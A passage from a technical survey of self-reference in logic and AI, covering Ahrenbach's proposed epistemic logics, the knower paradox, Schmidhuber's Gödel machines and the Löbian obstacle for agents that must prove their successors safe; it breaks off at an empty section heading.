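### Ahrenbach's replacement logics

Philosophers, economists and computer scientists usually describe ideal knowers and believers with a **modal logic**, which adds an operator such as "the agent knows that" to ordinary logic. In *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, Ahrenbach (2024) argues that the most popular of these logics fail for any agent that can think about self-referential sentences. The standard logics already meet Löb's three conditions, so they prove his theorem if they can also form the fixed-point sentences that his proof uses.

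- **S5**, the most common logic of knowledge, has distribution, necessitation and truth. It also has negative introspection, which means that an agent that does not know φ knows that it does not. Positive introspection follows from these.
- **S4**, which the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka preferred for knowledge, drops negative introspection and assumes positive introspection directly.
- **KD45**, the usual logic of belief, has distribution, necessitation and both kinds of introspection. In place of truth it has consistency: the agent never believes both φ and "not φ".

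Once a logic admits self-referential sentences, it proves Löb's theorem. In S5 and S4, the agent knows "if K(φ), then φ" for every φ, so by Löb's theorem it knows every φ, including 0 = 1. The truth axiom then makes 0 = 1 true. In KD45, the agent believes by necessitation that it is consistent. As in Gödel's second theorem, it then believes 0 = 1, which contradicts its consistency. Ahrenbach finds the same fault in Sarit Kraus and Daniel Lehmann's 1988 logic of knowledge and belief.

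He therefore removes positive introspection, which seems reasonable because people do not always know what they know. Both of his replacement logics keep distribution, truth and necessitation for knowledge, and distribution and consistency for belief. In both, the agent believes whatever it knows. They differ in how they tie belief to evidence.

- **Reasonable Belief:** if the agent believes φ, then it does not believe that it fails to know φ.
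- **Supported Belief:** if the agent believes φ, then it does not know that it fails to know φ. This is the weaker condition.

He rejects the stronger condition that an agent who believes φ also believes that it knows φ. He considers the condition overconfident, and it would bring back positive introspection.

### Whether the replacements survive self-reference

The knowledge half of both logics keeps truth and necessitation, so adding the knower sentence D produces Montague's contradiction. Ahrenbach cannot exclude D, because he holds that a logic for humans or advanced artificial agents must allow self-reference, and says his self-referential sentences could be about knowledge as well as belief. Removing positive introspection does not help, since Montague's proof never uses it. He calls a logic "Löb-safe" if it lacks one of the conditions for Löb's theorem or does not require consistency,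 which does not rule out a contradiction derived without Löb's theorem.

Dropping the truth principle as well would not protect either logic from the argument. Suppose the agent knows φ. Then it believes φ, and by Supported Belief it does not know that it fails to know φ. This is enough for a second version of the argument.

1. *If K(D), then K(not K(D)).* The theory proves "if D, then not K(D)", so necessitation and distribution give this.
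2. *If K(D), then not K(not K(D)).* This is the result just derived, applied to D.
3. *Not K(D).* Lines 1 and 2 give this.
4. *D.* By the equivalence, D follows from line 3.
5. *K(D).* This is necessitation again, and it contradicts line 3.

The argument works in both logics because Reasonable Belief implies Supported Belief. The condition meant to keep the agent's beliefs close to the evidence therefore leads to a contradiction of its own.

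The belief half of the first logic fails in the same way. An agent that believes it does not believe φ also believes that it does not know φ, because knowledge entails belief. By Reasonable Belief, it therefore never believes φ while believing that it does not believe φ. A type 3 reasoner that is sure of this about itself becomes inconsistent, as the third row of the table shows. The contradiction follows from the last five lines, with K replaced by B and D replaced by a sentence E equivalent to "not B(E)". Belief obeys necessitation in this logic because the agent knows every theorem and believes whatever it knows.

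The second logic imposes no such condition on belief alone. Without its principles about knowledge, it keeps only distribution, necessitation and consistency for belief, and these do not lead to a contradiction under self-reference. A series of stages shows why. At stage 0 the agent believes nothing, and at each later stage it believes exactly the sentences that were true at the stage before. The sentence E is true at stage 0, false at stage 1, true at stage 2, and so on. From stage 1 onwards the agent's beliefs obey distribution and contain no contradiction, because they are all the truths of a single stage. Each use of necessitation in a proof may delay the stage from which its conclusion holds, but a proof uses it only finitely often, so every theorem holds from some stage onwards. Since 0 = 1 holds at no stage, it is not a theorem.

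An agent that believes exactly the theorems of arithmetic together with these surviving principles of belief has only true beliefs, and one of them is that it is consistent. Gödel's theorem allows this because B is an undefined symbol in the agent's theory, and the agent has not identified its beliefs with the theorems of that theory. Positive introspection is true of this agent, but the agent cannot come to believe it as a general principle without becoming inconsistent, because it would then be a type 4 reasoner that believed in its own consistency. An agent that could read its own program and work out how it forms beliefs would discover this principle. This way around Gödel's theorem therefore depends on the agent not knowing how it works, which is a strange requirement for an agent that is supposed to redesign itself.

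Ahrenbach supports his logics with possible-worlds models, in which the agent believes φ at a world if φ is true at every world it considers possible from there. To show that Löb's theorem does not follow from his principles, he uses a world w from which the agent considers only a world v possible. From v it considers only v possible, and a sentence p is false at v. This model shows that the theorem fails in a language without self-reference, but E cannot be added to the model. The agent at v believes exactly what is true at v, so E would be true there if and only if it were not.

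The knower sentence D causes the same problem in every model where whatever the agent knows is true, since in these models the agent always considers the actual world possible. If D were false at some world, the agent would know D there, and so D would be true there. So D is true at every world. But then the agent knows D at every world, which makes D false. S5, S4 and KD45 also have models of this kind, and Ahrenbach rightly does not accept them as evidence that those logics can handle self-reference.

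### Belief as an operator

One could instead defend the standard logics by keeping self-referential sentences out of the language. In arithmetic, "provable" is a **predicate**, which applies to the code number that names a sentence. In modal logic, "the agent knows that" is an **operator**, which attaches directly to a sentence, as "not" does. The usual construction of a fixed-point sentence needs names for sentences, so it is unavailable for operators. S5 is consistent in its usual language. Grim (1993), in *Operators in the Paradox of the Knower*, quotes Montague and the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who both considered necessity unproblematic as an operator.

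Perlis replies that S5 is consistent only because its usual language can express so little. He extends modal logic with a way to describe substitutions in sentences and a weakened truth predicate that earlier work had shown to be consistent. The extended language contains a sentence equivalent to "the agent does not know that this sentence is true", and the truth predicate lets Perlis turn it into the knower sentence. Truth, distribution and necessitation then produce a contradiction, even though knowledge is still an operator.

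He also shows that any modal logic with unrestricted substitution is inconsistent, but this is weaker evidence about knowledge because the proof doesn't involve knowledge. It constructs a sentence equivalent to its own negation, as in the liar paradox. The first result is stronger evidence because its truth predicate led to no contradiction until the principles of knowledge were added.

Grim notes that several authors, including Tyler Burge and Brian Skyrms, had shown that some ways of treating necessity as a predicate avoid the paradox. He also argues that using operators instead is not enough to avoid it. The grammatical distinction between predicates and operators therefore matters less than it seems, because whether the paradox arises depends on which sentences the language can form and which principles apply to them.

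Perlis gives everyday reasons why a capable reasoner needs the dangerous resources. An agent may want to say that some of its beliefs are false, which requires it to talk about its beliefs in general. A listener also has to consider the result of replacing one expression with another to understand a remark like "If you had said 'John' instead of 'Mr. Smith', I would have understood." A program that rewrites programs makes such substitutions routinely.

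Ahrenbach also gives an example from game theory, where common knowledge of φ means that φ is true and everyone knows that φ is common knowledge. This definition is circular, but it is only weak support for his case, because it contains no sentence equivalent to the denial that somebody knows that sentence, and standard logics include common knowledge without contradiction. Arithmetic supports his case better. If an agent knows some arithmetic and treats belief as a predicate of sentences, the fixed-point method gives it a sentence like E, whether or not its designer wanted one. Smullyan's traveller can protect itself by refusing to believe the rules of the island, but an agent that uses arithmetic can't reject the equivalence, because it is a theorem.

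### The price of each escape

If a designer restricts the language, the agent can no longer reason freely about its own sentences and beliefs. If the designer drops necessitation, the agent does not know some of what the theory describing it proves. The theory may prove D, for example, but it cannot then show that the agent knows D. Ahrenbach considers dropping truth but rejects this because an agent could then know something false, which would go against the whole history of Western philosophy. He also considers dropping consistency for belief, but thinks the logic would then describe how people with contradictory beliefs think instead of setting a standard for reasoning well.

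Perlis avoids the contradiction by giving belief and knowledge different principles. In his system, believing a statement means being able to prove it, and knowing it means believing it when it is also true, in the weakened sense of "true" described above. Necessitation then holds for belief and the truth principle holds for knowledge, and Perlis proves that the combination is consistent. As a result, however, knowledge no longer covers all theorems. The agent knows that the cat is either on the mat or not on the mat. It also believes "E or not E", but the system does not prove that it knows this, even though it is a truth of elementary logic.

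The system also ties belief to proofs from a fixed list of axioms. If the agent learns something that does not follow from them, its word for "believe" still describes only what it could prove before. Perlis concludes that a reasoner can accurately represent its past self but not its present one. In his example, an agent with exactly two beliefs comes to believe "I have exactly two beliefs" and now has three.

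Letting beliefs change over time can also make them impossible to refute. Pavlovic and Pavlovic, in *From Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem to the completeness of bot beliefs* (2023), combine self-reference with belief updating to obtain belief systems that can adjust to explain every observed change. Because an agent with such a system can always make its beliefs fit what it observes, the fit is not evidence that the beliefs are true.

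Smullyan's modest reasoner keeps the most abilities. It can reason about any sentence, notice what it believes and understand how its beliefs fit together. But as long as belief is all-or-nothing, it must give up general trust in its own beliefs.

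## Gödel machines and the first statements of the problem, 2003 to 2011

Smullyan's reasoners only hold beliefs, but a self-modifying agent must also act on its conclusions. In *Gödel Machines* (2003), Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist at the Swiss research institute IDSIA, gave an exact design for a program that rewrites its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is worthwhile. He pointed out that ordinary learning programs have fixed parts that only people can improve. A Gödel machine can replace any part of its software, including the part that looks for improvements.

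### How a Gödel machine works

The machine runs for T time steps and receives rewards along the way. In the standard version, it tries to maximise the reward it can expect from the present step t until the end of its life:

u(s, Env) = E[r(t) + r(t + 1) + … + r(T) | s, Env]

Here, s is the state of the machine's memory, Env is the state of its environment, r is the reward at each step, and E is the expected value given s and Env. A designer can substitute any other formally defined goal.

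The initial software has two parts that run side by side. A problem solver, which can be any existing learning program, interacts with the environment. A proof searcher looks for a rewrite that it can prove useful. The searcher uses the usual axioms of arithmetic and probability, plus axioms about the machine and its task.

- **Hardware axioms** describe how each instruction changes the memory from one step to the next.
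- **Initial state axioms** give the original contents of the memory, including the code of the proof searcher. This is not circular, because a program can contain instructions for printing its own text.
- **Environment axioms** describe how the world reacts to the machine's outputs. They may only narrow the possibilities to a set of probability distributions.
- **Reward and utility axioms** define which inputs count as rewards, what each instruction costs and what the machine has to maximise.

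The machine then goes through four steps.

1. *Generate proofs.* The searcher runs programs that write proofs. It gives each program w a probability P(w), which is higher for shorter programs. In phase i, it runs every program whose probability is at least 2⁻ⁱ, for up to 2ⁱ × P(w) steps. A program with probability 1/64 gets one step in phase 6 and 1,024 steps in phase 16. These programs can extend a proof only by adding an axiom, applying a rule of inference or recording what the machine observes in its own memory.
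2. *Propose a rewrite.* The same program also writes a piece of code that would change the machine's software.
3. *Check for the target theorem.* This theorem states that at some time t₁, running the new code has higher utility than leaving the software as it is: u(state at t₁ with the switch on) > u(state at t₁ with the switch off).
4. *Switch.* If t₁ has not yet passed, the machine turns the switch on, waits for t₁ and hands control to the new code. This code may overwrite everything except a few records that the hardware controls, such as the clock.

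The machine only has to prove which utility is larger, without calculating either. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, pressing a lever always earns the maximum reward, but the problem solver begins with a very long set-up phase that earns nothing. A short proof shows that the machine should abandon the set-up phase and start pressing the lever.

### The global optimality theorem

Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem states that, if the goal is formally defined and the axioms are consistent, any rewrite a Gödel machine carries out has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find an alternative. The machine therefore won't make a small improvement when waiting for a better one would have higher utility. The unchanged software would go on searching, so the utility of leaving it alone already includes any better rewrites it would find later, and the target theorem would be false if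 waiting were better.

This argument requires the designer to assume that the axioms are true, not just consistent, because a false target theorem could follow from axioms about the environment that are consistent but mistaken.

In *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel*, Schmidhuber (2009) presented the design as a blueprint for an agent that uses its limited hardware in the best possible way. The theorem supports a weaker claim, because it compares a rewrite with waiting and does not guarantee that the machine will ever find a rewrite. The comparison also makes target theorems hard to prove, because the machine has to show that its present software would do worse than the rewrite, whatever it might discover later.

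Schmidhuber acknowledged that even with unlimited computing power, the machine must ignore improvements whose benefit it cannot prove. He wrote that these limits "should not worry us", since people cannot do much either when no proof exists. But people often make changes without proof. A programmer will install a faster version of a program after testing it, and most people would accept a chance to think faster without first proving their reasoning is sound.

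Schmidhuber also considered whether later self-changes might be destructive. In a later lecture, Serious Science's *Gödel Machine*, he repeated his answer that this is "fully taken care of", because a proof of the target theorem covers all the later changes that the first change leads to. This is correct for any rewrite whose target theorem is true, but it does not explain how the machine could prove such a theorem about a program that will later rewrite itself using proofs that do not exist yet.

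### Wei Dai's reply

In October 2004, Yudkowsky raised this difficulty on SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI. He thought that before the machine could replace its proof checker, it would have to prove "if the new checker accepts P, then P" for every P. If the new checker uses the machine's own axioms, these statements form the soundness schema, and by Löb's theorem a consistent machine cannot prove them all.

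Wei Dai, a computer engineer, replied that the purpose of a new prover is to find proofs faster, not to prove new theorems. The machine therefore only needs to show that both provers accept the same theorems, which can hold whether or not those theorems are true. If both provers use the same axioms and rules, this may be easy to prove, and Löb's theorem does not prevent the proof.

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Re: A difficulty with AI reflectivity*, answered that a faster copy is not necessarily an improvement. He imagined a machine whose problem solver repeatedly presses a button that delivers an electric shock. A rewrite that doubles the solver's speed preserves its behaviour exactly but makes the result worse, because the shocks come more often. The machine can count a faster prover as an improvement only if it assumes that the old one works well.

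He suggested a separate test for the proof checker. A new checker could replace the old one if it accepted only proofs that the old one would accept, while rewrites of the other software would still need a proof of higher utility. But some parts, such as the connection between the checker and the rest of the machine, would have to stay fixed, so the machine would no longer be fully self-modifying. He also thought the test would need new mathematics.

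Wei Dai thought that carefully chosen axioms could achieve the same thing without changing the design. Under these axioms, the only way to prove a new checker useful would be to prove that it accepted exactly the same proofs as the old one, but faster. In a second message under the same title (2004), Yudkowsky asked which axioms would do this. He had never seen a formal system for expected utility, let alone one that could prove facts about the usefulness of the program doing the proving.

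When LessWrong users returned to the question in 2011, one objected that Wei Dai's proposal lets the machine copy its prover but not the rule that allowed it to make the copy. Proving the two provers equivalent shows only that the new one is as reliable as the old. To conclude that the replacement is a good idea, the machine has to reason "this action is good if I am consistent" and accept that as sufficient. It cannot prove that actions that are good if it is consistent are good unconditionally, so it has no justification for giving its replacement the same rule.

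According to a further comment, a Gödel machine avoids some of this trouble because it only compares a new version with the old one. This would create a strange asymmetry, however, since the machine might adopt a program through its rewriting procedure yet block the same program from replacing it by any other route.

### Proofs that the old version has not seen

*Clarification of AI Reflection Problem*, the forum post that stated the dilemma, gives a more detailed argument about a simplified Gödel machine, A. A spends the first half of its time checking pairs, each containing a possible new agent A′ and a supposed proof P that A′ would do better than A at some task. If P is valid, A turns into A′. If A finds no valid proof, it spends the second half running its original problem solver.

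Suppose A′ has a faster proof checker than A. It will check more pairs than A, and may find an agent A″ with a proof P that A never reached. The post calls the pair (A″, P) *safe* if P fails to prove that A″ is better than A′, or if A″ really is better. A can establish that any one pair is safe by examining P. But doing this for every pair that A′ will read would take the time that the faster checker was meant to save.

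A therefore needs a general argument. Let φ be the sentence "A″ is better than A′".

1. A pair that proposes A″ is unsafe only if P proves φ and φ is false.
2. To prove that all such pairs are safe, A must prove "if some P proves φ, then φ", which is "if □φ, then φ".
3. By Löb's theorem, A can prove this only if it can also prove φ.

If A can prove φ, it does not need to rely on the judgement of A′ and could plan to turn into A″ itself. If A cannot prove φ, it cannot prove in advance that A′ would be right to act on a proof of φ.

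In practice, A′ has limited time and will read proofs only up to a certain length. A could try every proof up to that length, but that would duplicate the work of A′. The post appeals to a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Roughly, if A has a short enough proof that every argument for A″ within the limit is safe, it can also prove φ directly.

This argument is informal, and the post concludes only that A cannot use the intuitive reason for approving A′, which is that A′ will act only on valid proofs. Some other reason might work, so a Gödel machine could still improve itself. For example, A only has to rule out harmful changes in the case where A′ reaches the new pairs without first changing into something else. The post describes this extra assumption as very hard to work with. It is hard to prove anything about how a Gödel machine will behave, which is a serious drawback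 because the machine must do so before it can change.

The difficulty remains even if the proof searcher is permanent. The post also considers a fixed program that looks for proofs of the form "program B achieves utility of at least U" and runs the program with the highest proven U. This works well for ordinary programs. But if B would rewrite itself using the searcher's own axioms, the searcher cannot rule out that B will make a terrible change, so it cannot prove a high U for B and chooses a more conservative program.

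### A rewrite that only doubles the speed

A reader of the post asked whether the argument applies even when A′ is A with an unnecessary delay removed, so that it runs twice as fast. The answer depends on how A′ uses the time it saves. Suppose A has 100 hours and spends 50 searching for proofs and 50 on its task. A′ can search through the same proofs in 25 hours.

If A′ stops searching at that point, it never acts on a proof that A would not have read. If the search succeeds, A′ can wait and make the change at the hour A would have made it. If the search fails, A′ has 75 hours for the task instead of 50. A therefore only has to prove that its problem solver never does worse with more time. This is easy if, for example, the solver looks for a short route through a set of cities and keeps the best route found so far. A does not need to know whether its axioms are consistent, because A′ does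 at least as well in either case. Schmidhuber describes an alternative target theorem that requires only that a change do at least as well, instead of strictly better.

If A′ keeps searching for the full 50 hours, it reads twice as many proofs. It may then act on a proof that A would never have reached, so A again needs to trust their shared axioms in general.

Wei Dai's condition does not distinguish between these two cases. In both, the old and new provers would prove the same theorems given unlimited time, but what matters is which proofs they reach before time runs out. Schmidhuber suggested that it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher is worth the few resources the change would use. This is plausible if the machine uses the extra speed to finish its search early, but much less plausible if it uses the speed to search further.

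Self-improvement is promising largely because it could let the machine search further. The author's reply to the reader describes a machine that spends the first quarter of its time doubling the speed of its searcher, the next eighth doubling it again, and so on. Each stage lasts half as long as the one before but runs twice as fast, so it does the same amount of searching. After twelve stages, still within the first half of its time, the machine would have done as much searching as the original machine could do in three lifetimes. If the post's argument is right, the machine has no obvious way to justify these steps, and would be only about twice as fast as a comparable proof searcher that cannot change itself.

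### Comparing a rewrite with the default

In their 2014 paper on self-reference, Fallenstein and Soares identified another obstacle. Their agents have a component that suggests actions together with proofs, a verifier that checks the proofs, and a default action to take when no valid proof arrives. A Gödel machine fits this description if its default is to turn into another Gödel machine. Leaving its code alone counts as turning into an identical copy. To approve a rewrite, the machine must therefore prove that the rewrite is better than the copy.

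The copy uses the machine's own axioms, which the machine cannot prove consistent. If they were inconsistent, a target theorem would be provable for every rewrite, even a bad one. The copy might then receive a proof that relies on the inconsistency, for a rewrite that happens to be excellent. For example, if the present problem solver would earn 60 points out of 100 and a proposed rewrite would earn 90, the machine still has to rule out that the copy will happen to adopt a program that earns 95. It cannot do this by proving its axioms consistent. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that their own method for justifying safe rewrites does not carry over to Gödel machines.

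Some rewrites remain possible despite this obstacle. In the lever example, the machine earns the maximum reward at every step once it starts pressing. Even the luckiest copy would start later and lose the reward for the steps it missed, so the machine can prove that switching is better whether or not its axioms are consistent. The obstacle affects rewrites that fall short of the best possible result, which would include nearly all useful improvements in a complicated world.

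### Three responses

One response discussed in *Clarification of AI Reflection Problem* is to start the agent with a large stock of consistency axioms. The agent would accept PA, the statement that PA is consistent, the statement that this enlarged theory is also consistent, and so on. It could then trust a successor with fewer of these axioms, which could trust a successor with fewer still. Yudkowsky compared the stock to a telomere, the end section of a chromosome, which gets shorter as cells divide. In a 2004 message that Fidika (2004) quoted on SL4, he had already described how a prover with one consistency axiom would write a prover with none, which could not approve any further rewrites. An agent could also start with an infinite series of axioms and decide later how many its first successor needs.

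The post treats the added complexity of these axioms as a minor drawback. Its main objection is that people seem to reason about changing themselves more robustly than any such agent could. It is unclear whether the agent could ever justify turning into something that reasons about self-modification correctly. If not for that objection, the post would consider very strong initial axioms a feasible way forward.

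Another response is to use beliefs instead of proofs. Ames (2004), also on SL4, argued that people avoid trouble because they accept a reasonable level of doubt and check their ideas against the world, while a Gödel machine demands complete proof. Ames added that people can be uncertain about logical facts, and can be confident of something today without committing to it forever. But Ames warned that using beliefs replaces the old difficulties with subtler ones. For example, an agent should not believe that its degrees of confidence are accurate on every question.

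Schmidhuber allowed for some uncertainty by noting that a different outcome does not contradict a prediction made with probability below 1. This helps a machine cope with surprises in its environment, but it does not settle how far the machine should trust conclusions it has yet to reach.

Fidika argued that accepting doubt would not always help. He considered asking a program for the first random string of n bits, where "random" means that no program shorter than n bits can print the string. If n is large enough, the program and the question together are shorter than n bits. Any string the program prints is then not random, so the answer is wrong whatever confidence the program assigns to it. This limits what a program can compute without outside help, but it has little bearing on self-trust, because approving a faster proof checker does not require solving such a problem.

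The post allows that designers could also go ahead without solving the problem, since self-modification may matter little for intelligence or people may accept weaker justifications than proof. It does not rely on either possibility, because early design choices probably matter most when each improvement speeds up the next. More recent programs named after the Gödel machine do accept a weaker justification, testing their rewrites instead of proving them useful.

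## The Löbian obstacle in agents that build successors, 2012 to 2013

The arguments over whether a Gödel machine could approve its own replacement stayed informal. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff made the problem precise by designing a much simpler agent. According to *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky's announcement of their paper, they refined the work with Mihaly Barasz and Paul Christiano at a MIRI workshop in November 2012, and again at another workshop in April 2013. The paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), shows that an agent relying on proofs cannot in general approve a successor that relies on the same axioms, a result known as the Löbian obstacle.

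The word "tiling" compares a line of agents to identical tiles on a floor. A design tiles if an agent of that design can approve a successor with the same design and goal, which can approve another in turn, without end. *seeking collaborators*, a later call for research partners, gives a more general definition, in which a set of properties tiles if no self-modification will change those properties when both the agent and its successor have them. Researchers want designs that tile because most improvements to a program are small. If an agent could approve only successors that accepted different mathematics, even a minor repair would force a drastic change.

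### The agent and its task

The agent knows its world completely, and the world follows fixed rules. One part of the agent suggests actions, and another looks for proofs about them in a theory T. The agent takes an action only if it has proved that the action reaches the goal or leaves things undisturbed, and otherwise it does nothing.

Suppose the agent can write numbers into two registers, which are small stores in a computer's memory. It earns $20 for writing two numbers that add up to 8 and multiply to 12, earns nothing for leaving the registers unchanged, and loses $1,000 for any other change. An action is *good* if it earns the $20 or changes nothing. Writing 2 and 6 is good, but writing 3 and 5 is not, because their product is 15.

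The agent's rule protects it from loss but does not guarantee a gain. An agent that never finds the right numbers never writes anything, so it follows the rule and earns $0.

This agent, the parent, can now also build a successor that can write to the registers itself. The successor has the same goal, the same theory T and the same rule for acting. The parent could find 2 and 6 on its own in a task this small, but the example represents tasks that it could not solve alone. Under the Vingean principle, the parent must therefore approve the successor without working out which numbers the successor will write.

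### The step that fails

Good(x, y) stands for the sentence "writing x and y is a good action", and □ stands for provability in T. The parent can read the successor's code. Ideally, it would reason as follows for all numbers x and y at once.

1. *If the successor writes x and y, then □Good(x, y).* The successor's code allows it to write only numbers that it has proved good.
2. *If □Good(x, y), then Good(x, y).* **This line needs the soundness schema.**
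3. *If the successor writes x and y, then Good(x, y).* Chain lines 1 and 2.
4. *If the successor writes nothing, it leaves things undisturbed.* This again follows from the code.
5. *Whatever the successor does, it reaches the goal or leaves things undisturbed.* Lines 3 and 4 cover every case.
6. *Building the successor is a good action.* Line 5 is what the parent's own rule demands, so the parent may go ahead.

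Apart from line 2, the argument uses only elementary logic and facts about a program the parent can inspect. If T proved line 2 for all numbers, it would prove "if □Good(3, 5), then Good(3, 5)". By Löb's theorem, T would then prove Good(3, 5). But T also proves that Good(3, 5) is false, because 3 × 5 is not 12, so T would be inconsistent. A consistent T therefore does not prove line 2, and the parent cannot approve the successor by this argument.

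The parent cannot exclude the possibility that its successor will write 3 and 5. The successor would do so only if T contained a proof that 3 × 5 = 12, and T contains such a proof only if it is inconsistent. Anyone who trusts T can dismiss this possibility, but the parent would have to dismiss it by a proof in T. That would amount to proving T consistent, which Gödel's second theorem rules out. The parent therefore has no evidence against its successor and lacks only the assumption that T is consistent.

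The parent could avoid the obstacle in this example by building a successor whose code multiplies and adds the two numbers before writing them. It could then prove that the successor would never write a wrong pair, whatever T might prove about 3 × 5. This works because a short calculation settles whether a pair is good. If the goal instead depends on claims that no such calculation can settle, such as whether a program will stop on every possible input, the successor can rely only on its proofs, and the parent again faces the obstacle at line 2.

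### The ladder of soundness axioms

A parent can approve a successor that relies on a weaker theory than its own. In a ladder of theories, rung 0 is PA, and rung 1 is PA plus all axioms of the form "for every n, if PA proves φ(n), then φ(n)". These axioms strengthen the soundness schema because each one covers a whole family of sentences, as line 2 requires. A parent on rung 1 can prove line 2 for a successor on rung 0 and may therefore build it. Adding the same kind of axioms about rung 1 gives rung 2, and so on. If PA is sound, then every rung is sound, because each rung's new axioms concern only proofs in the theories below it.

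The ladder continues past the finite rungs. Rung ω contains all their axioms, and rung ω + 1 adds the soundness axioms for rung ω.

| Parent's theory | Soundness axioms it contains | Successors it can approve |
|---|---|---|
| Rung 0 (PA) | None | None on the ladder |
| Rung 1 | For rung 0 | Rung 0 |
| Rung 2 | For rungs 0 and 1 | Rungs 0 and 1 |
| Rung ω | For every finite rung | Any finite rung |
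| Rung ω + 1 | For rung ω and every finite rung | Rung ω and any finite rung |

In 1939 Alan Turing studied sequences of theories in which each stage adds the claim that the theory so far is consistent. Solomon Feferman showed in 1962 that if each stage instead adds axioms saying that the theory so far is sound, a suitably described sequence proves every true sentence of arithmetic at some stage. But finding a suitable description of the stages beyond the finite ones can be as hard as settling the sentence in question.

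In a hierarchy of theories where each can prove the soundness of those below it, an agent can approve only successors that use a lower theory than its own. A higher theory proves everything a lower one does, so proving the soundness of a theory at or above the agent's own level would also prove the soundness of the agent's own theory, which Löb's theorem rules out if that theory is consistent. An agent that starts at level 3 can therefore have at most three generations of successors, at levels 2, 1 and 0, and the last cannot approve a successor.

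Starting on an infinite rung only delays the last generation. There is no highest finite rung below rung ω, but the first successor has to use a specific one. If the parent picks rung 1,000,000, at most a million generations can follow that successor. An agent that rewrote itself once a second would reach that limit in less than twelve days.

A parent on rung ω × 2, which comes after ω, ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on, has more freedom. It could build a successor on rung ω + 1,000, whose descendants could take 1,000 steps down to rung ω and only then choose a finite rung. They can choose any finite rung, so nobody can say in advance how many generations there will be. The number will still be finite because ordinals cannot decrease forever, which is also why Goodstein sequences end.

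Alternating between two theories does not avoid the problem either. Suppose that T proves a theory U consistent and that U proves T consistent. An agent using T can then reason that if T were inconsistent, U could prove this by checking the proof of a contradiction in T. But U also proves that T is consistent, so U would be inconsistent. Since T proves that U is consistent, the agent can conclude that T is consistent too. T has now proved its own consistency, so it is inconsistent. The same reasoning applies to a cycle of any length.

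The limit on generations is less serious in practice than it sounds, because a designer could start an agent on rung 10¹⁰⁰ and no physical machine could rewrite itself often enough to reach the bottom. Stronger objections concern what the agent loses at each step and what its decisions imply about its own reasoning.

### What each generation gives up

Goodstein's theorem, which says that every Goodstein sequence ends, shows what is lost at the bottom of the ladder. PA proves that each sequence has a proof in PA that it ends, but it doesn't prove that they all end. On rung 1, a single soundness axiom is enough to prove that they all do, so an agent there could install a program that runs any user's Goodstein sequence to the end. Its successor on rung 0 could not approve the same program.

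Logicians measure such differences by how far along the ordinals each theory can justify induction. The towers ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω), ... approach a limit called ε₀, the smallest ordinal α for which ω^α = α. PA can justify induction up to any ordinal below ε₀, but not up to ε₀ itself. Rung 1 can justify it past ε₀ but not as far as ε₁, the next ordinal with that property, and rung 2 can justify it past ε₁ but not as far as ε₂. Each step down the ladder reduces how far induction can be justified, so successive agents might gain speed and memory while reasoning in weaker mathematical theories.

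How much this matters depends on the strength of the first agent's theory. If the line of successors starts with a strong theory, it keeps Goodstein's theorem until the last generation, and the theorems it loses earlier would seldom affect a practical decision. But the agent cannot pass on its mathematics intact, even though it has found no fault in it.

### Four requirements for a solution

The simplest of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's four requirements is indefinite tiling, meaning that each agent should be able to approve a successor as strong as itself, with no end to the series. A large supply of axioms is not enough to meet this requirement, and an agent cannot meet it by starting from any rung of the ladder.

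They also want an agent's general beliefs to agree with its beliefs about particular cases. The parent in the registers example believes that whenever the successor writes two numbers, there will be a proof that they are good, and it would accept any of these proofs if it saw it. Yet it does not believe that all the numbers the successor writes will be good. This is as odd as a person saying, "Whichever of these mushrooms I test, the test will convince me that it is edible, but I don't believe that they are all edible." Climbing the ladder does not remove the problem, since an agent on rung 5 has the same difficulty with proofs that use the axioms of rung 5.

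An agent should also approve of its own code. For a self-modifying agent, leaving its code alone is equivalent to building an identical copy. An agent on rung 5 can approve a replacement on rung 4 but not one on rung 5, so if it needed a proof before leaving itself alone, it would choose a weaker replacement over staying as it is. This problem doesn't appear in the model because the agent needs no proof to do nothing.

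The last requirement is that an agent that regards itself as part of the world should rely on a calculation equally whether it happens in the agent's own memory or elsewhere. The agent fails this requirement. If an identical machine in the next room reports that it has proved Good(2, 6) but does not show the proof, the agent can conclude only that a proof exists, and it has to search for that proof before it can act. If it had found the same proof itself, it would have written the numbers at once.

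Indefinite tiling directly affects whether a self-improving machine could keep improving itself, though a very high starting level might be enough for that. The other three requirements concern what it would take for such a machine to make sense by its own standards. According to the paper's abstract, these are "puzzles of rational coherence" that its technical repairs address only in part.

### Whether approval has to be a proof

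Yudkowsky's announcement, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, argues that if the axioms are true, the billionth proof is no more likely to mislead than the first, whereas a statistical test leaves a separate chance of disaster at every modification. A proof is still only as reliable as its axioms, and Yudkowsky denies that its purpose is to make people feel absolutely safe. He also expects the early stages of self-modification to take place inside a computer chip, which behaves predictably enough for proofs to apply.

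Readers replied that separate risks need not add up to a catastrophe. If the chances of failure at successive steps were 1 per cent, 0.1 per cent, 0.01 per cent and so on, the total would stay below 2 per cent. Another commenter asked what would make independent risks shrink so quickly.

A graduate student in machine learning suggested a rule that balances risks against each other. Suppose an agent's quality lies between 0 and 1, where 0 is irrecoverable disaster. The agent makes a change only if its expected future quality is at least its present quality. Since quality never exceeds 1, the chance of avoiding disaster is at least as high as the expected quality. An agent that starts at 0.95 therefore has at least a 95 per cent chance of never reaching 0, however many changes it makes. The commenter who spelled this out thought it described the aim without showing how to achieve it. An agent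 would still have to know that each change satisfied the rule, and a change that creates a successor depends on conclusions that nobody has reached yet.

Jonah Sinick doubted that the model was relevant. He thought that the first machine with general intelligence would probably consist of many interacting specialised modules, with no mathematically defined goal, and that perhaps ten billion other models were as likely to be realised as the paper's. Yudkowsky answered that mathematical ideas carry over from one design to another, and that an exact model lets people state exactly where it fails. For example, the paper's design does not extend directly to agents that act on probabilities, because new evidence can lower a probability but cannot invalidate a proof.

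Sinick reasonably doubted that real systems would resemble the model. The leading AI systems of 2026 are trained neural networks that do not choose their actions by formal proof. They may still face a similar difficulty in judging their successors, and Yudkowsky's defence depends on that possibility.

### Relying on a logic without asserting that it is sound

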